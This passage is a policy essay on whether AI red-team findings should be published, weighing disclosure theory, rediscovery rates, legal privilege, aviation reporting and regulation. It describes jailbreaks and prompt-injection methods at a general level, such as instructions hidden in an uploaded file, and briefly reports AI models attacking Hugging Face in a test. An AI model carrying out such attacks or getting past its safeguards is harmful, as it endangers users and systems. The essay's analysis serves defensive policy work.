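There is no standard version of the argument, and people who accept one premise may reject the others. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) accept a version of the first premise, warning that publishing exact attack prompts and reusable templates may make misuse easier. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, still published an overall grade for every system it tested.

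Ganguli and colleagues described "strong counter-incentives" to sharing, which gives some support to the second premise, but they wanted to change the incentives so that more organisations would publish where this is safe and beneficial. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* comes closest to the third premise, since it recommends that developers share incidents widely but recommends sharing only practices and tools from red teaming. The fourth has no obvious advocate, but the argument fails without it, because the public cannot judge a system if it never sees the findings and incidents reveal too little.

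Theories of disclosure and records of software flaws can help test the first premise, but the others need evidence about how companies change their testing when they expect to publish, who learns from incident reports, and how much of what red teams find never appears in an incident.

### When disclosure helps security

Computer security experts often say that there is no security through obscurity, while a Second World War slogan warns that loose lips sink ships. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, tried to work out when each is right. He asked how much a disclosure helps attackers, by pointing out a weakness they would have missed, and how much it helps defenders, by showing them how to fix it or alerting more of them to the problem. The answers give four cases. The red-teaming examples in the last column are not his.

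| Swire's name for the case | Help to attackers | Help to defenders | A finding that might fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open source | Little | A lot | A chatbot gives bad advice to people in distress |
| Military | A lot | Little | A jailbreak of one company's model, which the company already knows about |
| Information sharing | A lot | A lot | A prompt injection that works on several companies' agents |
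| Public domain | Little | Little | A well-known trick that developers already block |

The first example is a serious exception to the idea that publishing a finding helps attackers. A chatbot can fail a grieving user without being attacked, so publishing the failure gives attackers nothing to use, and it warns the people at risk. The same is true of many findings about bias or reward hacking.

For other findings, the value of secrecy depends largely on how often attackers can try. A hidden defence works best the first time an attacker meets it. Swire argued that secrecy is worth less in computer security because attackers can often probe a system repeatedly and cheaply, and learn from each attempt. Chatbots can be probed in this way. FAR.AI's random search found universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 at an average cost of about $58, so keeping one of them secret would not delay a determined attacker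 for long. The same search found none in GPT-5.6 Sol. Account bans also make repeated attempts more expensive. A secret weakness in a well-defended system is therefore more valuable to an attacker, and keeping it secret is likely to protect the system for longer.

The effect of disclosure also depends on who the defenders are. Swire concluded that disclosure helps defenders less when an organisation knows exactly who they are and can order them to improve their defences, as an army can. It helps them more when a system has many outside users, nobody can reach only the friendly ones, and no authority can make them all install a fix. A company that runs its own model is close to the army's position, because its engineers can add a filter for every customer at once. The developer of an open-weight model is close to the opposite position, and may not even know who needs the warning.

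In an early mailing-list reply, *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, Byrden (2004) objected to the idea that disclosure must either help or hurt security, since advocates of disclosure do not want to reveal every detail. The objection is fair to Swire's opening paradox but less so to his four cases, one of which has disclosure helping both sides. It is also a useful warning against treating all publication of red-team findings as the same, because reporting that "this model failed in 4 of 50 conversations" is very different from publishing the text of the four attacks.

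A company may also keep a finding secret for competitive reasons. Swire's follow-up, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, distinguishes these from security reasons. A developer that withholds an embarrassing finding can cite security even if its main concern is losing customers, and outsiders who haven't seen the finding can't easily tell which reason is the real one.

### Why AI may differ from software

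In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but held back its larger versions because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It described the gradual release that followed as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics borrowed arguments from the same field, saying that malicious groups could build such a model anyway, that defenders needed to study it, and that obscurity would not protect anyone. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that holding back the original was futile.

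Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, thought both sides of the debate had borrowed too readily from computer security. Publishing a software flaw often improves security because programmers can usually write a complete fix within weeks and send it to users automatically. In other fields, there may be no such fix. In 2003, for instance, a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only simple and complete protection was to stop using master keys. Locksmiths called the researcher, who came from computer security, irresponsible.

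Their framework compares what attackers and defenders each gain from a publication. On the attackers' side, two things matter most:

- whether they would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from other attackers;
- whether they can understand and use it, which depends on their skills and on how much else they need.

The people who gain most from a published finding are skilled enough to use it but not to discover it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill a "Goldilocks zone". Ready-made code extends the zone to less skilled people.

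Defenders, too, may already have the knowledge or lack the skill to use it. The framework also covers how many more people will work on a solution after publication, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws would.

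The weaknesses Shevlane and Dafoe had in mind are in society, although people sometimes read their argument as a claim that flaws in AI models cannot be patched. In one of their examples, criminals used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. The fraud worked because people recognise each other by voice, which a software update cannot change.

A jailbreak is a weakness in a product, so the comparison with software flaws has to be made case by case. A developer that runs the model itself can distribute a fix easily, but writing a good one is harder because patches for jailbreaks often stop the exact attack and leave the technique usable. The two software flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent were among the easier ones to fix, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

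The defensive case for publishing a flaw is weaker when a developer's own red team finds it, because the developer is the most important defender and already knows. Publication then helps defenders only if it warns other developers with the same flaw, lets customers protect themselves, attracts outside researchers or puts pressure on the developer to act.

Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to ask what decision about publication they would want the whole field to make. A researcher may argue that her paper makes no difference because someone else will soon publish the same result, but they reject this as a reason to publish, since everyone could use the same excuse at once.

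### How long secrecy keeps a flaw from attackers

A simple calculation shows how the speed of the fix and the chance of rediscovery combine. Suppose a red team finds a flaw and tells only the developer, who will take *F* days to fix it. Attackers do not yet know about the flaw but rediscover it at a constant rate of *r* per day.

The chance that attackers have found the flaw by day *t* is 1 − e^(−*rt*). Adding up this chance over all the days until the fix gives the expected exposure, which is the average number of days on which attackers hold a flaw that still works:

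expected exposure = *F* − (1 − e^(−*rF*))/*r*

If the red team publishes every detail immediately, attackers know about the flaw from the first day, so the exposure is the number of days until the fix. The figures in the table are illustrative, and the last column assumes that publication does not change the date of the fix.

| Chance of rediscovery per day | Days until the fix | Expected exposure under secrecy | Days of exposure that secrecy avoids |
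|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 31 days | 59 |
| 10% | 90 | 80 days | 10 |
| 1% | 365 | 268 days | 97 |
| 10% | 365 | 355 days | 10 |

In the first row, immediate publication reduces exposure only if it leads to a fix within 31 days instead of 90. That would take a lot of extra help or pressure. In the second row, publication needs to bring the fix forward by only ten days, because attackers would probably have found the flaw early anyway.

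The last two rows show that secrecy avoids at most 1/*r* days of exposure on average, however long the fix takes. That limit is 100 days at a rate of 1% and 10 days at a rate of 10%. If nobody can fix a flaw, secrecy only delays the exposure, though the delay may help if people use it to prepare.

Publishing a finding can barely reduce exposure when the flaw is fixed very quickly. If the fix takes one day, as it did with ChatGPT Agent, the expected exposure from keeping the finding secret is a little over an hour, even when *r* is 10%.

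### How often others find the same flaw

Nobody has a good estimate of *r* for flaws in AI models. The best-known figures are for ordinary software, and they disagree.

RAND researchers studied a private collection of exploits (working methods of attack) for software flaws that were not publicly known. The Intercept (2017) reported that other people discovered about 6% of the flaws in a typical year, and 40% over the collection's full 14 years. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, the chance that someone else would discover a flaw in the first 90 days was below 1%. If the rate was constant, keeping a flaw secret for those 90 days would give other discoverers less than half a day of expected time to exploit it. A red team that published immediately would need a fix almost the same day to leave users exposed for less time.

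The true rate of rediscovery was probably higher. Healey, of Columbia University, objected that the researchers counted only rediscoveries that became public. Criminals and intelligence agencies have good reason to keep the flaws they find secret, and their rediscoveries matter most to this question.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used a different dataset and found that 12.7% of flaws had more than one discoverer. The figure was 10.8% for Google's Chrome browser and 21.9% for its Android phone system. For those two products, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure. The risk of rediscovery therefore seems to be highest at the start, so a constant rate describes it poorly. If the 60% figure holds for Android alone, and the rediscoveries are spread evenly over the first month, a fix that takes 90 days would leave roughly 10 to 16 days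 of expected exposure, which is well above RAND's figure but far below the full 90 days.

Both studies predate AI systems that are good at finding software flaws. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, complained that researchers using automated tools were separately reporting the same bugs to a private mailing list. "AI detected bugs are pretty much by definition not secret", he wrote in a message that Tom's Hardware quoted. An older version of *Security bugs*, in the Linux kernel documentation, called for reporting flaws privately unless they were already public or trivial to discover, for example with a widely available scanning tool. The revised version requires anyone who found a bug with AI assistance to treat it as public.

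Linux bugs are software flaws, and a volunteer project overwhelmed with duplicate reports has practical reasons for such a rule. Still, the reasoning applies to red teams. A finding is unlikely to stay secret if anyone can repeat the search that produced it. FAR.AI built its attacks mostly from public components, so others could assemble similar ones, but few outsiders could afford to train an attacker like OpenAI's GPT-Red. The first premise is therefore more convincing for GPT-Red's findings than for a jailbreak that a competent hobbyist would find in an afternoon.

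How much a published jailbreak helps attackers depends partly on how easily they could find another. If a weak model has hundreds of working jailbreaks, publishing one gives attackers little they didn't already have, and fixing it does little to protect the model. On a strong model, where experts need hours or weeks to find a jailbreak, a published one may be the only one most attackers ever see.

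### What the calculation omits

The formula gives every day equal weight, but some days are more dangerous than others. A published flaw is available to everybody, while a rediscovered one may be known to only one criminal group. If publication led to ten times as many attacks per day, it would have to bring the fix within about 3 days, not 31, to do less harm in the first row of the table. However, one intelligence agency with a secret flaw might do more damage than a thousand amateurs using a published one.

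Severity multiplies the harm under both policies, so by itself it does not change which policy is better. But when a single use could be catastrophic, the most important figure is the chance that attackers get the flaw at all before the fix. At a rate of 1% per day over 90 days, this chance is 59% under secrecy, compared with close to 100% under immediate publication. If publication brought the fix within 20 days, average exposure would be 20 days, compared with 31 under secrecy, but someone whose main fear is one disastrous misuse could still reasonably prefer secrecy.

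The calculation also leaves out what customers could do to reduce the harm. If they learn of a flaw before it is fixed, they may be able to protect themselves, for instance by logging an AI agent out of their bank account. Publication can therefore help them even when it doesn't speed up the fix. But they usually need to know only what the agent might do and under what conditions, not how to make it happen.

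Flaws shared between models, such as prompt injections that work on several companies' agents, are harder to deal with. A red team that tells only one developer about such an attack leaves the others exposed. If it publishes the attack once that developer has a fix, attackers can use it against the developers that don't. For these flaws, *F* is therefore the time until the last important developer is ready.

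An open-weight model may never be fully fixed, because the developer can release a better version but cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded, and some owners will not want a safer one. Maple and colleagues therefore consider disclosure especially risky when attacks work on open-weight models, transfer between models or are easy to use at scale. Yet a business that hosts an open-weight model can add its own filters if it learns they are needed. Open-weight models also have the most defenders who can't be reached privately, so Swire's conditions favour telling the public, while the lack of a central fix favours silence. Publishing the type of weakness and how often it occurs, without the attack itself, gives businesses that host these models some of what they need.

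Finally, the comparison depends on how much publication speeds up the developer's repair. A company that knows its flaw will become public next month has a reason to finish fixing it. If nobody outside the company knows about the flaw, the repair could take 200 days instead of 90. Theories about attackers can't settle how large this effect is, because it depends on how companies behave.

### Anthropic's decision in 2022

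Ganguli and colleagues had to decide whether to release the 38,961 attacks their crowdworkers produced. They explained their decision in an appendix that lists the reasons for and against.

In favour of releasing the data, they argued that open sharing helps researchers learn about and fix failures more quickly. Others could use the data to train systems that recognise harmful text, develop automated red teaming or study how attacks work. A similar dataset of about 5,000 conversations was already public and seemed widely used, but the new one was larger and covered larger models, including some that Anthropic had trained to be safe. Few others could afford to collect the same data, because the crowdworkers alone had cost at least $60,000, and engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold.

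Against release, they listed several risks:

- someone could use the data to train a deliberately harmful model;
- critics could pick out the worst examples and create bad publicity for Anthropic;
- offensive material could upset readers;
- the filter for personal information might miss something;
- the attacks might reveal unknown weaknesses in products already in use.

The first risk was real. In June 2022 an independent researcher had trained a language model on posts from a notoriously racist section of 4chan, and later released it for others to use. The fear of bad publicity is the other kind of motive for secrecy, since it concerns the company's reputation rather than anyone's safety. Anthropic deserves some credit for acknowledging that fear in writing.

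Anthropic removed passages that its filter flagged as personal information and released the rest. It had consulted academic experts and a representative from each of three companies deploying language models, and they generally thought release would be helpful. Ganguli and colleagues admitted that they had still decided largely alone and had probably missed important perspectives. They wanted a neutral forum for such decisions.

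Publishing the dataset was a fairly easy case by Shevlane and Dafoe's criteria. In a sample of 1,000 conversations, the most common topics were discrimination, hate speech, incitement to violence, bullying, and non-violent misconduct such as lying. Most people who want to write an insult can do so without a dataset. The dataset also had real defensive uses, and a few of them needed thousands of examples rather than a summary.

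The high cost of the data is a good reason to share it with researchers who could not have paid for it. However, publishing it saves anyone training a harmful model the same expense. Such a person could be in the Goldilocks zone, with the skill to train a model but no way to collect so many attacks. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledged this possible misuse and judged the benefits to be greater, but offered no measurements of either.

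They also expected the problem to get harder as models became more capable, because red teams would uncover worse harms. Four years later, Maple and colleagues made a much more restrictive choice for MLCommons. They tested eight open-weight models with 264 harmful requests, first unaltered and then rewritten using known jailbreaks. The jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe replies across the models from 11.08% to 18.65%. MLCommons published its scoring rules, the error rates of its automated judges, each model's overall grade, and results by type of harm and type of attack, averaged over all the models. It withheld the attack prompts, the code and the identities of the specific attacks. Approved auditors and researchers can examine the full evidence under controlled conditions.

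Besides preventing misuse, MLCommons wanted to stop developers from training their models on the test prompts. But withholding this material prevents most readers from repeating the test. JailbreakBench, a similar benchmark, requires open publication of attacks for this reason. With MLCommons, outsiders have to trust whoever gets access. At the time of publication, the only outside check of the attacks that Maple and colleagues mentioned was a review by a member of the consortium.

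### Biological and cyber findings

The case for keeping details private is clearest when a model helps with biological weapons. Shevlane and Dafoe note that some viruses are very difficult to vaccinate against, so publishing a way to make one could help attackers without giving defenders a remedy. A red team that gets a model to produce such instructions has both the jailbreak and the model's answer on file, and both are dangerous. The developer may be able to block the jailbreak within days, after which publishing it does little harm on that model, but the answer remains dangerous even after the model is updated.

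The people most likely to benefit are those with some training who lack one or two steps, and they are also the people the premise is about. A state laboratory may not need the help, and a complete beginner may be unable to use it. Secrecy works better against the middle group if fewer people are searching and few of them can recognise a correct answer, because both would keep *r* low. There is little public evidence on either point.

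Maple and colleagues used similar reasoning to decide what MLCommons could publish. Because published results can't be recalled, they considered the worst realistic harm from each type of material instead of the typical harm. They asked how severe, widespread and reversible the harm would be, whether the material had lawful uses, how sophisticated the likely attackers were, and whether those attackers mainly lacked information or physical materials. By these criteria, material on weapons capable of mass casualties is risky to publish, because the worst outcomes are catastrophic and the need for specialised knowledge is a major obstacle for attackers. MLCommons expects never to publish results for that category in more detail than an average across all the models tested.

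Publishing only an average across models is a stronger restriction than withholding prompts. Even a table of scores can help attackers by showing which model to try first, but an average also hides the worst performer from buyers and regulators, who might want to avoid it or demand repairs. Experts can weigh these effects differently, as they did for child sexual exploitation. MLCommons gave that category equal scrutiny because the content has no lawful purpose, but child-safety specialists said that results for individual models would help organisations that respond to such abuse. MLCommons expects to publish those results in future. For now it withholds individual results for every type of harm because it cannot yet give reliable margins of error. Inaccurate scores could mislead the public even if they didn't help attackers.

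Cyber findings are also difficult because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. A security team may want to know exactly how an AI agent broke into a test network so that it can close the same gap in its own. If thousands of organisations run the vulnerable software, many will be slow to install a fix, so an attack can remain useful to attackers long after the developer considers the problem solved.

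A jailbreak that makes a model help with hacking is different. A hospital that reads the exact prompt that persuades a model to write malicious code cannot change the model's safeguards, and it learns nothing from the prompt about the weaknesses in its own computers. The model's developer can use the prompt, and other developers may want to test their own models against it, but a red team can share it with all of them privately.

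Many more people can use the knowledge that such a jailbreak exists. UK AISI's experts developed one for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and the public learned this without learning how they did it. A bank can use that information when deciding how quickly to install its security updates. The same information may encourage a criminal to look for a jailbreak, but he still has to find one.

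## Would compulsory publication make companies test less?

A company largely decides how hard to red-team its own product, so a rule that forces it to publish every finding could lead it to test less and find fewer problems. The case for keeping findings private relies on this prediction and on the claim that the public can judge a company well enough from incidents alone.

### What a company gains by not looking

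Suppose the furniture retailer is considering a thorough red-team exercise that costs $200,000. Its managers think there is a 30% chance that the chatbot has a serious flaw. The exercise would find it, and fixing it early would save the company $2 million. If findings stay private, the exercise is worth 0.3 × $2 million − $200,000, or $400,000 on average. Now suppose the retailer has to publish the flaw and expects to lose $1.5 million in sales and lawsuits as a result. Finding the flaw is then worth only $500,000, and the exercise loses $50,000 on average. (All the figures are invented.)

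In general, testing is profitable for a company when *q*(*L* − *E*) is greater than *c*, where *q* is the chance of finding a flaw, *L* is the loss the company avoids by fixing it, *E* is the cost of publication and *c* is the cost of the test. *L* excludes harm to customers that the company doesn't have to pay for, so skipping a test can be profitable even when it harms others.

Managers can reduce the number of findings by ordering a shorter or weaker red-teaming exercise, or by asking for the results by telephone. Outsiders would be less likely to notice this than a cancelled exercise.

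Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, identify a similar problem in reporting laws. If a company has to report only what comes up in a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum for the assessment, the company gains by skipping it or doing it less rigorously. They still want more reporting, and think minimum requirements can reduce the problem.

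Little direct evidence exists on whether AI companies would test less. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues described "strong counter-incentives" to sharing findings. This supports the idea that publication has drawbacks for a company, but it does not show that a company would test less to avoid them. In that case, Anthropic had already done the testing, and it released the attacks voluntarily.

Outside testers weaken the incentive to avoid testing. If there is a 50% chance that somebody else will find and publish the retailer's flaw, not testing saves the retailer only half the expected cost of publication, and a red-team exercise is worth $175,000 on average. A duty to publish is therefore most likely to discourage testing of models that outsiders cannot examine, such as those a company uses only internally.

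### Sending the work through lawyers

In the United States, people who sue a company can usually demand its relevant internal documents. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer made to get or give legal advice, and a related rule protects material prepared for litigation. A company that hires its red team through its lawyers can try to claim these protections for the results.

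Lawyers also have a good reason to take part in the testing itself. In *Legal red teaming, one year in* (2025), the law firm DLA Piper, which sells such testing, plausibly argues that engineers often cannot foresee legal problems. Its staff question a client's chatbot to see whether the answers might break the law, for example on consumer protection or children's privacy. They have tested a shopping assistant and chatbots for patients.

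*Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, published in 2024 by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that courts do not keep the results of routine business testing confidential just because a lawyer took part. It recommends following the example of Target, an American retailer that ran two parallel investigations after a data breach, one for business purposes and one directed by lawyers.

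The best evidence of how this affects security work comes from ordinary cybersecurity. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023), based on interviews with lawyers and specialists in security, risk and insurance, found that lawyers dominate the response to cyberattacks partly because they are supposed to be able to keep the results confidential. According to the FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, lawyers said they had tried to prevent risk assessments that flagged glaring vulnerabilities, for instance with red labels. The Stack reported that investigators were often told not to describe anything as best practice.

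A report tends to be easier to keep legally privileged when it is less useful to engineers. An article on JD Supra, a legal news site, warns that detailed technical findings and recommended repairs make a report look like a business document, which courts are less likely to protect. Sharing the report widely also weakens the claim to privilege. Debevoise's *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026) says that giving a privileged document to an insurer can forfeit the protection. The law firm says courts have increasingly "chipped away" at these claims, though hiring the investigators through outside lawyers still helps.

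Companies also face some pressure to test their systems and keep records. TechTarget quoted a conference speaker who expects regulators and company boards to ask for documentation of how a company tested its systems. A company without written records may avoid having an awkward document used against it in court, but it may also struggle to show that it took reasonable care.

These findings support the prediction that fear of exposure makes companies write less down, but give less support to the stronger claim that companies would stop testing. Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022) reports that participants in the same study generally thought the benefits of preventing attacks far outweighed the risk that someone would use the documents against the firm.

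The study also complicates the case for keeping red-team findings private while making incidents public. Route Fifty describes how lawyers limited written incident reports after a court ordered one company to hand over its analysis of a breach. If exposure makes companies investigate less, keeping red-team findings private will not solve the problem for incidents, which companies would still have to disclose.

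### How aviation encourages people to report

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about when it was safe to descend. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

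Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American pilots, air traffic controllers and others who notice a hazard or make a mistake. NASA cannot punish them, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can, normally waives the penalty for a pilot who broke a rule unintentionally and reported it to NASA within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents, and it depends on the pilot's recent record.

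A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents and publishes its conclusions, naming the airline and the aircraft type. The law prevents people from using the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, although they can use much of the underlying factual material.

Aviation's approach to safety reporting seems to closely resemble the proposal to keep findings private and make incidents public. In both aviation and AI, the people who know most about a near miss may suffer for reporting it, but other organisations could learn from it. Aviation also shows that a safety system can treat a person's report of their own mistake differently from a crash.

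But NASA also removes identifying details from the reports and publishes many of them in a searchable database. Pilots who report get protection from punishment, and other pilots still learn what went wrong. Applied to red teaming, this example would support publishing findings without company names more than withholding them.

The protection also mainly covers individuals who made honest mistakes. A red-team finding is usually more like a defect in an aircraft's design than an individual's mistake. Aircraft manufacturers have to report certain defects to the FAA, and when the FAA orders a repair, it publishes the order. Manufacturers also have to pass prescribed tests before an airliner can carry passengers. Aviation's confidential reports therefore supplement compulsory testing, which is not required for most AI products.

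NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, so one pilot is hard to identify among them. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, so a detailed finding could reveal which company it came from even without a name. An attacker may also be able to use an AI finding, which is less common with reports of pilots' mistakes. That is a reason to leave out the attack itself, but it has little bearing on whether a company should admit that its safeguard failed.

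### What secrecy hides besides attacks

Users are often the people most exposed to a product's flaws, but they can't check a safety claim if the company withholds its findings. A company that says it found and fixed every serious problem may be telling the truth, but a careless company could make the same claim by deciding what counts as "serious" after seeing the results.

Compulsory publication could even reward thorough testing. Arnold and Llerena observe that when reporting is voluntary, companies that offer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. If every company had to publish, an honest company would no longer look worse than competitors that had said nothing. The company could also show customers what it had fixed.

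In *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, Friedler, Singh and colleagues argue that red teaming works best when organisers disclose their findings and give outsiders access to the system. They base this partly on the large public exercise at DEF CON in 2023, where more than 2,200 people attacked models from eight developers. Judges accepted about half of the submissions as successful, and in more than 1,000 of them a model revealed a hidden credit card number.

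Eight developers were evidently willing to risk embarrassment by letting strangers test their systems publicly. However, the organisers had fixed all 21 challenges in advance, and the White House had publicly announced the developers' participation. The event shows that companies will accept some public testing under those conditions. It is weaker evidence of whether they would look hard for their worst weaknesses if they had to publish whatever they found.

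### The exercise whose report never came out

In October 2024, Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that runs AI evaluations, held a red-team exercise at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes it as part of a NIST programme. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak et al., 2025), a paper by organisers and participants, refers only to an "undisclosed U.S. government partner".

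The organisers recruited the red team through an online contest open to any adult living in the United States. They enrolled 457 people and chose the team from the 30 highest scorers. One participant wrote in the blog post *Red Teaming 2* that over 500 people competed and that developers now have to worry about humanities PhDs who can break their models. The Decoder reports that about 40 researchers took part in the exercise, but that figure may include people outside the invited group.

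Four companies had applied to have their systems attacked. The targets were Meta's Llama language model, Anote's platform for building AI models, Synthesia's generator of video avatars, and a security system from Robust Intelligence, which now belongs to Cisco. The participants split into two teams and looked for failures in six categories taken from NIST's guidance on generative AI. They also had to judge whether that guidance was useful to a red team.

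The participants found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards in two days. Some systems disclosed personal data or gave help with cyberattacks, and Llama's safeguards failed in several languages other than English. The participants also found some of NIST's categories too vague to be useful.

They wrote a report, but it never came out. The blog post *unofficial publication* (2025), written by a participant, confirms this and dates the decision not to publish to around January 2025, during the change of US administration. WIRED broke the story that August. According to The Decoder's summary, several people familiar with the matter said the report was withheld to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said publishing such work had been "very difficult" under President Biden as well.

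One participant suspected opposition to work on diversity and inclusion. Another theory was that the government had turned its attention to weapons of mass destruction. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment, so the explanation rests on unnamed sources. In July 2025, the Trump administration's own AI action plan called for the same kind of red teaming.

Kennedy and colleagues returned to the conference in October 2025 with a short paper on how they designed the exercise. It does not list the 139 findings or their severity, and the full report does not appear to have come out since. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the 139 methods mostly exploited the same few weaknesses, or whether the companies fixed them.

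None of the reported reasons for withholding the report concerned attackers. Security might have justified removing the details of some attacks, but an attacker gains nothing from learning that NIST's categories are vague. NIST's AI centre, CAISI, has published lessons from other red teaming in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

The case is weaker evidence about how companies would behave, since the reported pressure was political. All four companies volunteered, and company representatives attended. But it is unclear what the companies had been told about publication, so the exercise cannot show whether they would have taken part if publication had been guaranteed.

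### Can the public rely on incidents?

Incident reports show what happens in ordinary use, which a red team can only imitate. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, outside experts and employees of rival companies examined the public facts and raised questions about the test environment and the instructions the models had received. Arnold and Llerena argue that further investigation will be better because this discussion was public.

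But people can report only the incidents they notice, so a company with poor monitoring could report fewer than a company with good monitoring and the same weaknesses.

Raw incident counts are also misleading. Suppose one company has 50 incidents in 100 million conversations and another has 2 in 1 million. The second company has far fewer incidents, but its rate is four times as high. Readers can correct for this only if both companies publish how much people use their products.

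A clean record is weak evidence of safety when the disaster in question is rare. A system with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year has about a 90% chance (0.98⁵) of getting through five years without one. A red team might find the weakness during that time, while a regulator who waited for an incident would learn about it too late. Existing reporting laws also leave gaps, and Arnold and Llerena doubt that the laws in three US states clearly cover even the Hugging Face attack.

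The claim that the public only needs information about incidents is therefore much weaker than the claim that publication affects testing. The public also needs some information from tests, though not the text of every successful attack.

### Trade secrets

A company may also want to keep a finding from its competitors. Hattingh (2025) explains in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* that almost any information can qualify as a trade secret if the company keeps it secret and it has commercial value because competitors don't know it. Trade secrets can include model designs, training data, and knowledge of which approaches failed.

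Some red-team material could easily qualify as a trade secret. Hattingh gives the example of a new testing procedure that a rival could copy after learning its basic idea. By contrast, a rival could not build much with the fact that a safeguard failed in 4 of 50 attempts. The company might be embarrassed and lose customers if that failure rate were published, but this does not by itself make the rate a trade secret.

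In September 2025, Hattingh examined draft transparency laws in New York, California, Michigan and Illinois. All four would have let developers remove trade secrets from the safety plans they had to publish, with no procedure for challenging those removals. He proposed requiring companies to disclose a secret when the public needs it to understand a catastrophic risk, and letting state officials contest what a company leaves out. Members of the public can already request similar challenges for hazardous chemicals.

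American law treats trade secrets as property, which makes early promises of secrecy hard to reverse. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court considered a law that let the Environmental Protection Agency publish data about pesticides, including data Monsanto had submitted under an assurance of secrecy. According to Hattingh, the court ruled that publishing the data submitted under that assurance would be an unlawful taking of property, but that the agency could publish what Monsanto submitted later without one.

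### Minimum tests, pooled results and confidential reports

The simplest way to keep companies from testing less is to make testing compulsory too. The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to conduct and document adversarial testing. A company under this duty cannot legally avoid unfavourable findings by skipping tests or leaving the results unrecorded.

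In the retailer's case, any expected fine above $50,000 would make the thorough exercise cheaper than having no exercise. But the retailer could still run a token exercise for $10,000. A useful minimum standard therefore has to cover the testers' skills, the time they get and the version they attack, and someone outside the company has to check that it is met. Even then, a law that requires 20 days of work cannot ensure that the testers are imaginative.

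A law can also encourage testing by making the findings valuable to the company. As DLA Piper described it in 2025, Colorado's AI law gave companies a defence against some claims if they had discovered a violation through red teaming and then fixed it. Such a defence could lead to arguments over whether the fix was good enough.

Companies have less to lose from publication if results are pooled or names are removed. NIST (2025) replaced names with labels such as "Application A" in its report on the pilot evaluation from which the organisers had picked the Arlington red teamers. Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues. NIST also used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones, such as getting a chatbot to reveal the ending of a television series instead of private information.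 This let it publish the red team's instructions in full. Three example applications scored between 2.88 and 3.55 out of 10 for risk under red teaming, but they had different tasks, and NIST warns readers not to compare them.

The US Department of Defense also published overall results from a test of chatbots for military medicine, again organised by Humane Intelligence. CDO Magazine reported that more than 200 people took part, including clinicians and healthcare analysts. According to Fox, in *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*, the department planned to turn the results into reusable tests. Such tests help people who build or buy later systems, even if they never see the original attacks.

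However, pooled results don't show customers which product to avoid. They also protect companies less when only a few take part, because readers may guess which company did worst. Arnold and Llerena still think laws should allow companies to combine and anonymise their reports, so that governments can learn about problems without punishing those that found them. Combined reports are better for finding common weaknesses than for holding a particular company to its promises.

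Confidential reports to a regulator can include the names and details that pooled results leave out. They spare the company most of the public embarrassment but still let the regulator demand a repair. Voluntary cooperation has already worked in a similar way. CyberScoop reported that government testing of OpenAI's systems found flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI repaired before the public heard about them. Compulsory reports would also cover companies that would rather not cooperate.

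The drawback is that the public then has to trust the regulator as well as the company. Arnold and Llerena warn that a report is much less useful if it sits in a state agency that cannot act on it, and they criticise state laws that restrict sharing. A government can also have its own reasons not to publish, as the unpublished NIST exercise shows. Staying silent would be harder if the regulator had to publish at least which companies tested, how much they tested and how many serious findings remain unfixed.

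Requiring a minimum level of testing, keeping the details confidential and publishing a summary would work better together than any of them would alone. The law should state from the start which information the regulator may later publish. Otherwise a company could rely on the *Monsanto* ruling and argue that it had handed over its findings on a promise of permanent secrecy.

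## Which parts of a finding are published, when, and who decides?

People who argue about publishing a red team's findings often mean different parts of those findings. For example, UK AISI's experts took six hours to find a jailbreak for GPT-5.5. One person may be arguing about whether to publish the time it took, and another about whether to publish the jailbreak itself.

### The parts of a finding

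A finding has six main parts: the fact that a flaw exists, its severity, the effort needed to exploit it, the method, the working attack and the fix. The method is the general approach, such as hiding instructions in a file that a customer uploads. In that example, the working attack is the file itself. Someone who knows only the method still has to write a working attack, which may take an afternoon or several weeks.

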